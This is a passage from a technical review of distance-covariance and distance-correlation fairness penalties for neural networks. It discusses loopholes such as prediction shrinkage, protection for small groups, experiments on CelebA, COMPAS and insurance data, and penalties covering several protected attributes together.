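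The prediction loss only partly prevents this. Suppose a model gives half of all people a score of 0.9 and the rest a score of 0.1, and that 90 per cent of the first half and 10 per cent of the second half have the outcome. Suppose also that there are two equally large groups, and that 70 per cent of one and 30 per cent of the other get the high score. If the two scores are instead s apart and centred on 0.5, dCov² between score and group is 0.04s. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, is lowest at s = 0.8.

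Suppose the model can change only s. Setting the derivative of the penalised loss to zero gives

0.9/(1 + s) − 0.1/(1 − s) = 0.04λ.

At λ = 10 the solution is s = 0.5, so the scores become 0.75 and 0.25. The penalty falls by 37.5 per cent, from 0.032 to 0.020, but the model still flags 70 per cent of one group and 30 per cent of the other. At λ = 20 the best s is zero and everyone gets the same score. A real network can also change who gets a high score, but shrinking the scores slightly always adds little to the loss, because the loss is flat near its minimum.

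*FAIRRET* (Buyl, Defrance and De Bie, 2024), a software framework for fairness penalties, includes a penalty that avoids a version of this problem. It divides each group's average score by the overall average and measures how far the ratio is from 1, so multiplying every score by the same number does not change the penalty. But the division does not stop scores from moving towards 0.5. In the example, each group's deviation from 1 falls from 0.32 to 0.20 at λ = 10. Buyl and colleagues also point out that fairness statistics computed from scores only approximate the fairness of yes-or-no decisions. A developer should therefore measure the gap between groups in the final decisions as well as in the scores.

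Shrinking the predictions is less of a loophole when the prediction itself is the amount people receive or pay. If an insurer moves all premiums towards the average, the difference between what men and women pay becomes smaller.

### Distance correlation as the penalty

Distance correlation does not change when the distances between predictions all shrink by the same factor, so a model cannot lower a distance correlation penalty this way. Kasieczka and Shih (2020) chose it for this reason in *DisCo Fever*, where they trained classifiers for particle physics.

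The drawback of dCor is that its denominator approaches zero as the predictions become nearly constant, which can happen early in training. If all predictions lie a tenth as far apart, dCor is unchanged but its gradient with respect to the predictions is ten times as large. At exactly constant predictions the ratio is 0/0, and the convention that dCor is then zero provides no useful gradient. The ratio is also 0/0 if everyone in the batch belongs to one group. Adding a small constant to the denominator avoids both failures, but once the predictions are close enough together, the model can again reduce the penalty by moving them closer still. Kasieczka and Shih found that fairly large batches, of 2,048, helped with numerical stability. At that size they saw no practical benefit from the bias-corrected estimator.

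In *On the Versatile Uses of Partial Distance Correlation in Deep Learning*, Zhen, Meng and colleagues replaced the ratio with its numerator, subject to upper limits on the distance variances. Features can still shrink when the aim is to minimise dependence, because constant features satisfy any upper limit and make the numerator zero. Preventing this would require a lower limit. In practice, they found ordinary gradient descent sufficient.

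Developers must also decide whether to penalise dCor or its square. For a yes-or-no prediction and two groups, dCor is proportional to the gap between the groups' positive rates if the overall rate stays fixed. The penalty's gradient with respect to the gap therefore stays constant in size as the gap closes, whereas the gradient of dCor² shrinks towards zero. The bias-corrected estimate of dCor² can be negative, in which case it has no real square root, so penalising the square is safer with that estimator.

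### Weak protection for small groups

Because dCov² is small when one of two groups is small, a penalty based on it protects minorities weakly. If one group makes up 5 per cent of the population, the factor 2p²q² is about 0.0045 instead of 0.125, so the same difference in predictions adds 28 times less to the training objective than with equal groups. A λ that nearly equalises predictions between two large groups may barely reduce the difference when one group is small. With dCor² as the penalty, the same difference adds about five times less than with equal groups.

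Unequal group sizes also affect whose predictions move. When the minority is 5 per cent of the population, each of its members is in a different group from 95 per cent of people, while each majority member is in a different group from only 5 per cent. If the two groups' predictions are well apart, the penalty therefore pulls each minority prediction 19 times as strongly, on average, as each majority prediction. Minority predictions move more as a result, even though the penalty as a whole is weak.

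Small batches make the problem worse. If a minority group makes up 5 per cent of the data, about 19 per cent of random batches of 32 contain none of its members, and the penalty for those batches is zero.

One remedy is to penalise the energy distance instead. Another is to compute the penalty on batches with equal numbers from each group. Balancing the batches does not change the goal, because independence still means that every group has the same distribution of predictions. Both remedies give more influence to estimates based on few people, so they need larger batches or a smaller step size.

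### Huang and Liu's experiments

Huang and Liu tested the two penalties, V and its conditional version, on four data sets. Adult and ACSIncome contain American survey data, and the task is to predict whether a person has a high income. The protected attribute is gender in Adult and race in ACSIncome. CelebA has over 200,000 photographs of celebrities, and UTKFace has about 20,000 photographs of faces. The batch size was 1,024 for the survey data and 256 for the photographs.

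They compared their penalties with five kinds of rival:

- a penalty on an approximation of HGR maximal correlation;
- Fair Mixup, which smooths the model's behaviour along paths between examples from different groups;
- FERMI, which penalises a form of Rényi information;
- Dist-Fair, an earlier method that uses distance covariance to learn internal features;
- FairDisCo, a similar method that assumes normally distributed features and was impractical for the photographs.

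Huang and Liu plotted accuracy against unfairness on Adult and ACSIncome, averaged over ten runs. The ordinary distance covariance penalty was among the methods with the best trade-offs for demographic parity, and the conditional version was among the best for equalised odds.

The next table gives the results for predicting whether annotators had labelled a person in CelebA "attractive", with gender as the protected attribute. The parity gap is the difference between the two genders' rates of positive predictions, in percentage points. The equalised-odds gap is the difference between the genders' rates of correct predictions, calculated separately for people with and without the label and then averaged.

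| Method | Accuracy (%) | Equalised-odds gap | Parity gap | Training time on CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 82.2 | 20.5 | 39.7 | 44 min 38 s |
| Distance covariance | 80.6 | 0.6 | 24.1 | 45 min 38 s |
| Conditional distance covariance | 80.3 | 0.3 | 24.4 | 54 min 59 s |
| HGR | 80.4 | 1.2 | 24.7 | 47 min 24 s |
| Fair Mixup | 79.1 | 1.3 | 25.2 | 1 h 6 min 31 s |
| FERMI | 80.6 | 0.5 | 24.8 | 6 h 14 min 49 s |
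| Dist-Fair | 70.7 | 13.1 | 26.2 | 2 h 17 min 7 s |

The distance covariance penalty almost eliminated the equalised-odds gap and reduced accuracy by 1.6 points. FERMI did equally well but took eight times as long to train. The penalty adds little time because comparing 256 predictions with each other takes very little computation compared with running a large network on 256 photographs. On Adult, training took 59 seconds with the penalty, 56 seconds without it, and almost seven minutes with FERMI.

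The parity gap of 24.1 points is harder to square with the method's purpose, since ordinary dCov² is zero only under demographic parity. Huang and Liu blame the imbalance of the data, and their counts bear this out. In the test set, 65 per cent of women and 25 per cent of men have the label "attractive". If a model has the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate for both genders, then

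parity gap = (true positive rate − false positive rate) × (difference in how common the label is).

At 80.6 per cent accuracy, with errors spread evenly between the two labels, the first factor is about 0.61. The second is 40 points, so the parity gap must be near 25 points. A model that satisfies equalised odds at this accuracy therefore cannot come close to parity. Even a classifier with access to every true label would have to misclassify at least 15.6 per cent of people to flag men and women equally often.

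For the yes-or-no decisions, the reported gaps correspond to a dCov² of 0.035 without the penalty and 0.013 with it, so much of the dependence remained. The imbalance does not explain why training stopped there. A stronger penalty would have reduced the parity gap further, but the equalised-odds gap would eventually have started to grow again. The reported model seems to lie between the unpenalised model and parity, near the point where the two genders' error rates match.

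This account fits a comparison by Liu and colleagues, who used HSIC, the kernel counterpart of dCov², as a penalty on the Adult dataset. With gender as the attribute, the penalty cut the parity gap from 16.5 to 2.7 points, but the gap in true positive rates rose from 8.4 to 18.5. With race, the parity gap fell less, from 13.5 to 7.9, and the gap in true positive rates also fell, from 9.3 to 2.1. A developer who penalises ordinary dependence should therefore decide in advance which criterion matters and check both.

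Huang and Liu's other image tasks show a similar pattern. Each cell gives the accuracy, the equalised-odds gap and the parity gap, in that order.

| Predicted label and attribute | No penalty | Distance covariance | Conditional version | FERMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wavy hair, gender (CelebA) | 83.1 / 19.2 / 31.0 | 81.8 / 1.1 / 17.7 | 80.5 / 0.9 / 16.0 | 80.7 / 1.8 / 16.7 |
| Attractive, young or not (CelebA) | 82.1 / 22.9 / 46.1 | 78.8 / 7.5 / 34.4 | 78.7 / 4.2 / 28.4 | 78.7 / 7.6 / 28.3 |
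| Attractive, gender and youth together (CelebA) | 82.1 / 24.4 / 34.6 | 77.5 / 8.1 / 23.3 | 77.7 / 7.8 / 23.5 | 76.9 / 9.4 / 22.6 |
| Age, gender (UTKFace) | 80.8 / 9.2 / 18.9 | 81.4 / 0.8 / 12.1 | 80.8 / 0.7 / 11.5 | 81.0 / 2.6 / 13.6 |
| Age, race (UTKFace) | 82.2 / 14.7 / 25.7 | 78.1 / 1.3 / 9.9 | 79.8 / 1.2 / 11.8 | 80.1 / 2.3 / 9.6 |

The conditional penalty gave a smaller equalised-odds gap than the ordinary one in all six image tasks, as intended, though several of the differences are within the variation between runs. The ordinary penalty gave the smaller parity gap in only three of the six, which is weak support for using it to achieve parity. However, with only one result per method in each task, it is impossible to tell whether a difference comes from the penalty itself or from the strength at which it was applied. Comparing whole trade-off curves, like those for the survey data,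 is fairer.

Dist-Fair's results on UTKFace show that fairness gaps can be misleading when read without accuracy. With gender as the attribute, its parity gap was 1.2 points, by far the smallest of any method. But its accuracy was 58.5 per cent, lower than the 59.4 per cent achieved by always predicting the more common age class.

### Uses in physics, privacy and network comparison

Several groups had already used distance correlation as a penalty for purposes other than fairness. Kasieczka and Shih used it to train classifiers that separate jets (sprays of particles from a collision) produced by a W boson from background jets. Physicists look for new particles as bumps in the distribution of jet mass. A classifier that selects background jets of a certain mass more often than others can create such a bump without any new particle. Leaving mass out of the inputs doesn't solve this, because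 other inputs are correlated with it, just as proxies are correlated with a protected attribute.

Kasieczka and Shih added λ × dCor² between mass and the classifier's output to the training loss, computed only over the background jets in each batch. The main alternative was adversarial training, in which a second network is trained to predict the mass from the classifier's output while the classifier is trained to make that prediction fail. The two approaches removed dependence about equally well for a given classification performance. Training with the penalty was much easier because it added one setting to tune, while the adversary added a second network and more than doubled the number of settings. Kasieczka and Shih credit this partly to the penalty keeping the objective convex, but the four-person example contradicts that claim. Their more convincing reason is that training with the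 penalty minimises one quantity that is bounded below, instead of seeking a balance between two competing networks.

In *NoPeek*, Vepakomma, Singh and colleagues (2020) used the penalty to protect privacy in split learning, where a hospital or phone runs the first layers of a network and sends the resulting values to a server, which runs the rest. The server might be able to reconstruct the images from those values, so they penalised the distance correlation between the two. In one experiment, this reduced the distance correlation from 0.6 to 0.22, with a much smaller relative loss of accuracy. They then trained a network to reconstruct the images, and most faces were unidentifiable. This shows that one attack failed, and they note that a better-designed attacker may exist.

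Their appendix also derives a formula for the gradient, but it uses squared distances, and with those a distance covariance of zero does not imply independence. Their published code is better to copy because it uses ordinary distances and computes the gradient by automatic differentiation.

In 2022, Zhen and colleagues used distance correlation to compare the features of different neural networks, even when those features have different numbers of components. They also trained a second network with a penalty on the distance correlation between its features and those of the first. They wanted the second network to resist images altered to fool the first, since such images often fool other networks of the same design. They used partial distance correlation to examine what one network had learned that another had not.

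### Work from 2025 and 2026

Calculating conditional distance correlation directly requires storing a table of n × n × n numbers. For a batch of 1,024, that is over a billion numbers, or about 4.3 gigabytes at the usual precision. *DISCO* (Kavak, Wolf and Wachinger, 2025) makes the conditional penalty more practical by rearranging the formula so that it needs only n × n tables, of about 4 megabytes each, without changing the result. A second version saves memory by calculating the dependence around only m of the n observations. Huang and Liu's matrix formula already used n × n tables, but Kavak and colleagues apply the saving to the correlation, which a model cannot lower just by shrinking its predictions. Across six data sets, their methods matched or beat existing ways of removing known biases.

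Kavak and colleagues also state two limits of any such penalty. A constant prediction satisfies the independence criterion, so the criterion is useful only with a prediction loss. The data must also contain counterexamples. If every training photograph of a waterbird shows water, no penalty can enable a network to tell the bird from its background.

Researchers have also used the penalty in medical imaging and particle physics. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) includes it in a benchmark of methods that discourage networks from basing diagnoses on irrelevant features. Albrecht, Bertolin and colleagues (2026), in *Decorrelation of neural networks from particle lifetimes*, tested it on the software that selects collisions at the LHCb experiment at CERN. Without a penalty, its neural networks were less likely to keep long-lived particles. The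 table shows how many percentage points of simulated particles the selection lost for each additional picosecond of lifetime above 4 picoseconds. MoDe is an alternative penalty that compares the distributions of scores in different lifetime ranges.

| Network | No penalty | Distance correlation | MoDe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-track candidates | 2.5 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Three-track candidates | 2.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

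Albrecht and colleagues preferred MoDe to distance correlation. Distance correlation flattened the selection partly by losing particles with intermediate lifetimes, while MoDe kept them. This is a better reason for their preference than the slopes, because the differences in slope between the two penalties are well within the statistical uncertainties. The selection has to depend on lifetime at very short lifetimes, where most candidates are background. The version of MoDe they used permits a simple curved dependence there, whereas distance correlation penalises every kind of dependence, including the kind the selection needs.

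## Fairness across several protected attributes at once

A model can treat men and women alike, and two ethnic groups alike, while treating some combinations of sex and ethnicity much worse than others. Kearns, Neel and colleagues named this problem fairness gerrymandering in 2018. Correcting for each attribute separately does not solve it, and can extend it to people it did not affect before.

Suppose a bank's applicants form four equally large groups, the men and women of ethnic groups A and B. The bank approves 20 per cent of the men in group B and 60 per cent of the applicants in each of the other three groups. Men therefore have a lower approval rate than women overall, and group B has a lower rate than group A. The last column shows the smallest changes to the approval rates (measured by the sum of their squares) that remove both gaps.

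| Applicants | Initial approval rate | After separate corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Men, group A | 60% | 60% |
| Men, group B | 20% | 40% |
| Women, group A | 60% | 40% |
| Women, group B | 60% | 60% |
| All men / all women | 40% / 60% | 50% / 50% |
| All of group A / all of group B | 60% / 40% | 50% / 50% |

After the corrections, the approval rate is 50 per cent for each sex and each ethnic group. But the rate for men in group B is still 20 points lower than for men in group A, and the rate for women in group A has fallen from 60 to 40 per cent.

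Lee and colleagues therefore require the prediction to be independent of the whole vector of attributes. This guarantees parity for every combination of attributes and for each attribute on its own.

### Three penalties

The simplest penalty for several attributes is the sum of the distance covariances between the prediction and each attribute, with one weight for all or a different weight for each. In the bank example, this penalty is zero after the corrections, so it cannot detect the remaining unfairness.

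Lee and colleagues propose two alternatives. One is JdCov, the joint distance covariance of the prediction and all the attributes, with the constant c set to 1. The other is their own measure, CCdCov, which joins the attributes into one vector and computes the ordinary distance covariance between that vector and the prediction.

The next table gives the population values for the bank example, with each attribute coded 0 or 1.

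| Penalty | Initial decisions | After separate corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of separate terms | 0.020 | 0 |
| JdCov | 0.025 | 0.005 |
| CCdCov | 0.017 | 0.003 |

CCdCov detects the remaining gaps because it uses the Euclidean distance on the joined vector, so applicants who differ in both attributes are √2 apart. Summing separate terms is equivalent to using the Manhattan distance, under which those applicants are 2 apart. As in the earlier coin example, this sum misses dependence on combinations of attributes.

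Both joint penalties still give less weight to gaps that appear only in combinations. A 20-point gap between men and women adds 0.007 to CCdCov, while the 20-point gaps left after the corrections add 0.003. For JdCov, the figures are 0.010 and 0.005. With three yes-or-no attributes, a gap that appears only in three-way combinations counts about a quarter as much as an equal gap between men and women under either penalty. Adding attributes to CCdCov also weakens its protection for the existing ones. With sex alone, the 20-point gap between men and women would add 0.010, but an unrelated second attribute lowers this to 0.007 and a third to 0.005.

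Huang and Liu had already penalised dependence on gender and youth together, in experiments on CelebA. Lee and colleagues describe this method as restricted to categorical attributes. Huang and Liu tested it only on such attributes, but the formula for dCov² works equally well with ages or incomes.

### How CCdCov relates to the separate terms

Lee and colleagues split CCdCov into the sum of the separate distance covariances and a remainder. Their printed formula contains two slips, but the correct version is short. Let a_k be the distance between two people on attribute k. The distance on the joined vector is r = √(a₁² + … + a_d²), and the sum of the separate distances is m = a₁ + … + a_d. Squaring m gives r² plus twice the product of every pair of different attributes, so

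m² − r² = 2 Σ_{k<l} a_k a_l.

Dividing both sides by m + r gives

r = m − g, with g = 2 Σ_{k<l} a_k a_l / (m + r).

The estimator of dCov² is linear in the distances for either variable. Replacing r by m − g therefore gives

CCdCov = Σ_k dCov²(Ŷ, S_k) − G,

where G is the same estimator with g in place of the attribute distances. In the bank example after the corrections, the separate terms are zero and G is −0.003, which gives 0.003 as before.

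The printed version sums over all k and l instead of only k < l, so it counts each pair twice and includes each attribute paired with itself. It also reverses the sign of the remainder. These errors do not affect the experiments, because the program computes the distance covariance directly from the joined vector. The sign is also correct in a numerical example in the paper, which uses 1,000 observations of two independent normal variables and the sign of their product. The separate terms are 0.0003 and −0.0005, and the remainder is 0.0472.

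A large remainder is not reliable evidence that the prediction reacts to combinations of attributes, although Lee and colleagues interpret it that way. If approval depends on sex, with a 20-point gap, but not on ethnicity, the separate terms add up to 0.010 and CCdCov is 0.007, so the remainder is −0.003 even though combinations play no part. To find out whether combinations matter, an analyst should compare the predictions across subgroups directly.

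### Units and coding

All three penalties require a numerical code for each attribute, and the code determines how much the attribute counts. In the recidivism experiment below, Lee and colleagues code sex as 0 or 1. They one-hot code ethnicity, giving each category its own column that is 1 for people in that category and 0 for everyone else. They rescale age so that the youngest person, aged 18, is 0 and the oldest, aged 96, is 1.

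Two people of different sexes are then 1 apart. Two people from different ethnic groups are √2 apart, because their codes differ in two columns. Two people whose ages differ by 20 years are only 20/78, or 0.26, apart. For two people from different ethnic groups, a 20-year age difference raises the distance on the joined vector only from 1.41 to 1.44, so their age difference has little effect on CCdCov. Measuring age in decades instead would raise the distance to 2.45.

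This coding also makes the influence of age depend on a single person. If the oldest defendant were 70 instead of 96, every age difference would count 1.5 times as much.

The coding of the attributes matters at any finite λ, where the penalty removes only some of the dependence. It does not change which predictions have a population penalty of zero, as long as different values get different codes. To give the attributes more equal influence, a developer can divide each attribute's code by the average distance between two people on that attribute before joining the codes. For JdCov, Chakraborty and Zhang's scale-free version has a similar effect. A developer may still have good reasons to give one attribute more weight than another.

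### Choosing the penalty weight

The procedure for choosing λ has four steps.

1. Set aside 20 per cent of the data for the final test, and tune the network's size and training settings on the rest without a penalty.
2. Split off 30 per cent of the remaining data for validation, and train models with a range of values of λ on what is left, using ten random starting points for each value.
3. Compare the accuracy and fairness of these models on the validation data, and choose λ.
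4. Tune the settings again with the chosen penalty, retrain on all the data outside the test set, and evaluate the model once on the test set.

To find a sensible range for λ, Lee and colleagues suggest dividing the unpenalised model's prediction loss by its penalty. For JdCov, one should first subtract the part of the penalty that depends only on the attributes, because it has no effect on training. In the recidivism data, this part makes up about a quarter of the penalty's starting value.

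They measure fairness by the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

Σ_s π_s × KL(predictions in subgroup s, all predictions),

where π_s is the subgroup's share of the population. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here is the average, within the subgroup, of the logarithm of the subgroup's density of predictions divided by the overall density. With these weights, the sum is exactly the mutual information between the prediction and the subgroup. It is zero only if every subgroup has the same distribution of predictions. A continuous attribute such as age has to be cut into bands first, so differences within a band go unnoticed.

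This measure has an advantage over the penalty itself because moving all predictions closer together by the same factor lowers dCov² but leaves the divergence unchanged, provided that the density estimation method adapts to the spread of the predictions. Lee and colleagues also report the share of prediction variance that lies between subgroup averages, but they do not use it to choose λ because subgroups with equal averages can have different distributions. They also reject p-values for choosing λ because p-values depend heavily on sample size.

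The divergence is not very sensitive to disparities affecting small subgroups because it weights each subgroup by its size. If a subgroup made up 0.5 per cent of the population and its predictions overlapped with nobody else's, the divergence would be only about 0.03, the level the penalised recidivism models reach. A developer should therefore also inspect the worst-treated subgroups, even though estimates for small ones are noisy.

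### Predicting reoffending

The first application uses the COMPAS data to predict whether a defendant will reoffend within two years. The network has five inputs: sex, ethnicity, age, number of prior offences, and whether the charge is a felony. The first three are also the protected attributes. Lee and colleagues include age, which is debatable in this setting, to show that the method can handle a continuous attribute. For the divergence, they divide age into three bands, which gives 2 × 4 × 3 = 24 subgroups.

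They chose λ = 25 for CCdCov and λ = 10 for JdCov because these values gave nearly the same divergence on the validation data. The table shows the results on the test set.

| | No penalty | CCdCov | JdCov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 66.3% | 63.2% | 64.6% |
| Ranked probability score | 0.213 | 0.224 | 0.222 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.188 | 0.030 | about 0.03 |
| Variance between subgroup averages | 25% | 9% | 10% |

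For a yes-or-no outcome, the ranked probability score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, coded 0 or 1, so lower is better. A little under half of the defendants reoffended, and predicting that overall rate for every defendant would score about 0.248. The unpenalised model improves on this by 0.035. The penalised models lose between a quarter and a third of that improvement, which is a larger loss than a drop of two or three points in accuracy suggests.

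The difference in accuracy between the two penalties, about 18 people in a test set of roughly 1,200, is weak evidence that JdCov is better. The second round of tuning also produced different networks for the two penalties. The CCdCov model had three layers of 128 nodes and trained on batches of 256, while the JdCov model had two layers of 512 nodes and trained on batches of 1,024.

The validation results give a better comparison because all the models had the same settings. JdCov with λ = 20 and CCdCov with λ = 80 both gave a validation divergence of 0.021. JdCov scored 0.222 and CCdCov scored 0.224, so JdCov kept slightly more accuracy at that level of fairness.

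Both penalties made the predicted risk vary less with age, but differences remained among the youngest and oldest defendants. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the small sample, since only 71 people in the training set were over 65. The coding of age is another plausible cause, because it gives age little influence on the penalty.

To test the effect of small numbers, they duplicated training examples until every combination of age in years, sex and ethnicity that occurred in the data had at least 30 examples. This made the predictions more even across ages, but the CCdCov model's validation score worsened from 0.218 to 0.233 and the JdCov model's from 0.220 to 0.235. Each model lost about half of its remaining advantage over a constant prediction. Duplication also cannot help with missing combinations. The training data had nobody aged 83, and the model still predicted a risk of zero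 for Hispanic men of that age.

### Pricing motor insurance

The second application predicts the number of property damage claims for 100,000 motor policies. The protected attributes are the policyholder's gender and region. There are ten regions, and region could act as a proxy for ethnicity or income. Gender and region are close to independent in these data (a chi-squared test gives a p-value of 0.60). The model uses neither as an input, but it does use population density, which can reveal a good deal about the region.

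Lee and colleagues chose stronger penalties here (λ = 40 for CCdCov and λ = 30 for JdCov) because insurers must comply with rules against discriminatory pricing. Poisson deviance in the table measures the gap between predicted and actual claim counts and is zero for a perfect prediction.

| | No penalty | CCdCov | JdCov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson deviance | 0.5450 | 0.5494 | 0.5538 |
| Ranked probability score | 0.1225 | 0.1231 | 0.1237 |
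| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.0282 | 0.0018 | 0.0015 |
| Variance between subgroup averages | 8.1% | 0.6% | 0.6% |

The penalties removed about 94 per cent of the divergence and raised the deviance by 0.8 and 1.6 per cent. Because claims are rare and largely random, even a good model can only slightly outperform a constant prediction, so these small increases could erase much of the model's advantage. We cannot tell how much without the deviance of a constant prediction.

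CCdCov kept slightly more accuracy than JdCov at a similar level of fairness, the reverse of the result for reoffending. The accuracy results from these two applications therefore give no general reason to prefer either penalty.

A tutorial on the same data, agi-lab's *Beyond pairwise correlation*, trains all three models with the settings tuned for the unpenalised one. Either penalty again makes the predictions vary much less across gender and region, even without retuning the network.

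An insurer also needs its predictions to add up to the right total, which a penalised network does not guarantee. Lee and colleagues recommend correcting the total after training. Multiplying every prediction by the same factor would do this without making the predictions depend on gender or region.

Neither application tests the sum of separate distance covariances. Lee and colleagues left it out because it can miss unfairness to combinations of attributes, but including it would have shown whether this happens on real data. In the COMPAS data, men, African-Americans and young people each have higher reoffending rates, so penalising each attribute separately might have removed most of the disparity. The applications also include no rival method. They compare the penalty only with a version of it that covers a single attribute, white versus non-white, which leaves large differences by sex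 and among the non-white groups.

### Does JdCov penalise dependence that the model cannot remove?

JdCov cannot reach zero when the attributes are related to each other. Lee and colleagues argue that some of the higher-order terms containing the prediction then cannot reach zero either, whatever the model predicts, and that penalising these terms makes training unstable at large λ.

The definition does not support this argument, because the third-order term is zero whenever one of the three variables is independent of the other two together, and the same holds at every order. If the prediction is independent of the attribute vector, the average inside each integral is the average of the prediction's factor, which is zero, multiplied by the average of the remaining factors. Every term containing the prediction is therefore zero, even if the attributes are strongly related.

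Using U for a centred distance with its sign reversed, as before, JdCov splits into two parts:

JdCov(Ŷ, S₁, …, S_d) = E[U_Ŷ (1 + U₁) ⋯ (1 + U_d)] + JdCov(S₁, …, S_d).

The second part does not involve the prediction, so it adds nothing to the gradient. The first part is the sum of all the terms containing the prediction, none of which can be negative. It is zero exactly when the prediction is independent of the attribute vector. A small change to the earlier proof for mutual independence shows this. With two attributes, if the pairwise terms containing Ŷ are zero, the average inside the third-order integral reduces to the difference between the joint characteristic function of all three variables and f_Ŷ f₁₂, where f₁₂ is the joint characteristic function of (S₁, S₂). If this difference is also zero, Ŷ is independent of the pair, whether or not S₁ and S₂ are independent of each other.

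JdCov and CCdCov therefore reach their population minimum for the same predictions. At a finite λ, they can still lead to different models because they weight the kinds of dependence differently. Subtracting JdCov(S₁, …, S_d) from the JdCov penalty would make its minimum zero without changing the gradient. The bias-corrected estimate from any batch also splits into a part containing the prediction and a part containing only the attributes, and the first part averages to zero when the prediction is independent of the attributes.

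The validation results for COMPAS fit this account. The table gives the measured JdCov and Jensen–Shannon divergence for models trained with each penalty.

| λ | JdCov, CCdCov penalty | JdCov, JdCov penalty | Divergence, CCdCov penalty | Divergence, JdCov penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0236 | 0.0236 | 0.1942 | 0.1942 |
| 10 | 0.0071 | 0.0063 | 0.0499 | 0.0286 |
| 20 | 0.0063 | 0.0060 | 0.0324 | 0.0213 |
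| 40 | 0.0061 | 0.0060 | 0.0237 | 0.0191 |
| 60 | 0.0060 | 0.0061 | 0.0217 | 0.0194 |
| 80 | 0.0060 | 0.0061 | 0.0212 | 0.0196 |

JdCov levels off near 0.0060 under both penalties, as one would expect if most of what remains is dependence among sex, ethnicity and age.

These figures are only slight evidence of instability. Under the JdCov penalty, the divergence rises from 0.0191 at λ = 40 to 0.0196 at λ = 80, while the share of variance between subgroup averages falls from 7.7 to 7.1 per cent. Sampling error could easily explain this rise in divergence. The validation set has about 1,500 people in 24 subgroups. Even if the predictions were independent of the subgroups, sorting them into just three ranges would give an average divergence of about 23 × 2/(2 × 1,500), or 0.015.

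The comparison with CCdCov is also uneven. At λ = 80, the largest value tested, CCdCov reached a divergence that JdCov had reached at λ = 20. The experiment therefore did not use a large enough λ to bring CCdCov into the range where JdCov stopped improving.

A separate plot of predicted risk by age provides somewhat stronger evidence of a problem. With a larger λ for JdCov, predicted risk began to rise with age in some subgroups. Two explanations are consistent with the mathematics.

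- **Noisy estimates.** JdCov multiplies a factor 1 + U for each attribute, and this factor is large when two people share a rare characteristic. Suppose there are three yes-or-no attributes, each present in 10 per cent of people. A pair who share all three has a weight of 2.62³, or about 18, compared with 1.06 for a pair who have none of them. A few such pairs can dominate a batch, and they are more common when the attributes are positively related. Dependence among the attributes could thus make training less stable by adding noise, even though it leaves the optimum unchanged.
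- **The optimiser.** Lee and colleagues use AdaHessian, which divides each step by an estimate of the objective's curvature. The penalty consists of absolute differences between predictions, whose slope jumps where two predictions are equal, and the curvature estimate misses these jumps. A large λ makes this error more important, and settings tuned without a penalty may then suit the training poorly.

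Training JdCov with larger batches or a different optimiser, at the same λ, would help to separate the two.

The formula printed by Lee and colleagues omits Chakraborty and Zhang's reversal of the sign of the centred distances, so taken literally it makes the odd-order terms negative. In the bank example after the separate corrections, JdCov would be −0.005 instead of 0.005, and training would reward unfairness to combinations of protected attributes. The printed formula alone does not show which sign the experiments used, but anyone writing their own version should follow Chakraborty and Zhang.

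### Other methods for several attributes

Few other penalties accept several attributes of different types. Lee and colleagues note that one penalty based on mutual information handles numerical predictions but only discrete attributes. Another, based on HGR maximal correlation, handles continuous attributes but only one at a time. InfoFair (2022) penalises the mutual information between the prediction and all the attributes taken together, but does not handle continuous attributes.

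The closest alternative is FairCOCCO, which Tennison Liu and colleagues introduced in 2022. It uses kernels to measure the dependence between predictions and attributes, and accepts several attributes of any type for both classification and regression. It scales the result to between 0 and 1, much as distance correlation rescales distance covariance. This scaling requires inverting n × n matrices, which takes about n³ steps for a batch of n people, compared with n² for the distance covariance penalties.

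Lee and colleagues present this difference in computation as a main advantage of their penalties. The difference is decisive for a calculation on a whole data set, since with 80,000 policies n² is 6.4 billion and n³ is 512 trillion. But they train on batches of 128 to 1,024 people. For a batch of 256, n³ is about 17 million, roughly the number of multiplications needed to pass the batch through one network layer with 256 inputs and 256 nodes. FairCOCCO may therefore be fast enough for training, and only a direct comparison could show which method gives the better trade-off between accuracy and fairness.

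Kearns and colleagues train a model against an auditor, which searches for the subgroup whose treatment differs most from the average, taking the subgroup's size into account. This targets the largest disparity, whereas a distance covariance penalty adds up dependence over the whole population and can leave one small subgroup much worse off. In the worst case, the search can require a great deal of computation, because the number of possible subgroups grows quickly with the number of protected attributes.

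Mutual information is still used as an alternative. *MIFair*, by Monnier, George and colleagues, uses it both to measure bias and to reduce it during training, including for combinations of attributes and for predictions with more than two classes. Mutual information does not depend on how the categories are coded, which avoids the problem of units. But it treats every combination of attributes as a separate category, so the data for each one become scarce as attributes are added. For example, the COMPAS data contain fewer than 20 Hispanic men of any given age in years. Distance covariance makes better use of such data because it treats a 30-year-old and a 31-year-old as nearly the same.

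## Removing protected information from learned representations

Penalising one model's predictions does not protect other models that use the same internal features. A neural network classifier usually consists of an encoder, which turns the input into a list of features called the representation, and a head, which turns those features into a prediction. Developers often keep an encoder and train new heads on it, for newer data or a related task. If the penalty acted only on the first head's predictions, the features may still contain information about sex or ethnicity, and a new head trained only for accuracy will use whatever part of that information helps.

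The alternative is to penalise dependence between the features R and the protected attribute A. If R is exactly independent of A, so is the output of any later head that uses only R, however it is trained.

Features that are approximately independent of a protected attribute can still produce predictions that depend strongly on it. If two groups are equally large, and a single feature is 0 for everyone in one group and 0.001 for everyone in the other, the energy distance is 0.002, so dCov² is only 0.125 × 0.002 = 0.00025. Yet a head that flags everyone above 0.0005 separates the groups perfectly. Shrinking the features therefore lowers dCov² without removing the protected information. This is easier to do with features than with predictions, because the head can scale the features back up and leave the prediction loss unchanged.

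The dCov² between a long feature vector and the group label A can be small even when the vector contains A. If the only feature is A itself, coded 0 or 1, dCov² is 0.25 when the groups are the same size. Adding 767 features of independent standard normal noise lowers it to about 0.003, although a head can still recover A from the original feature.

### Two methods from 2022

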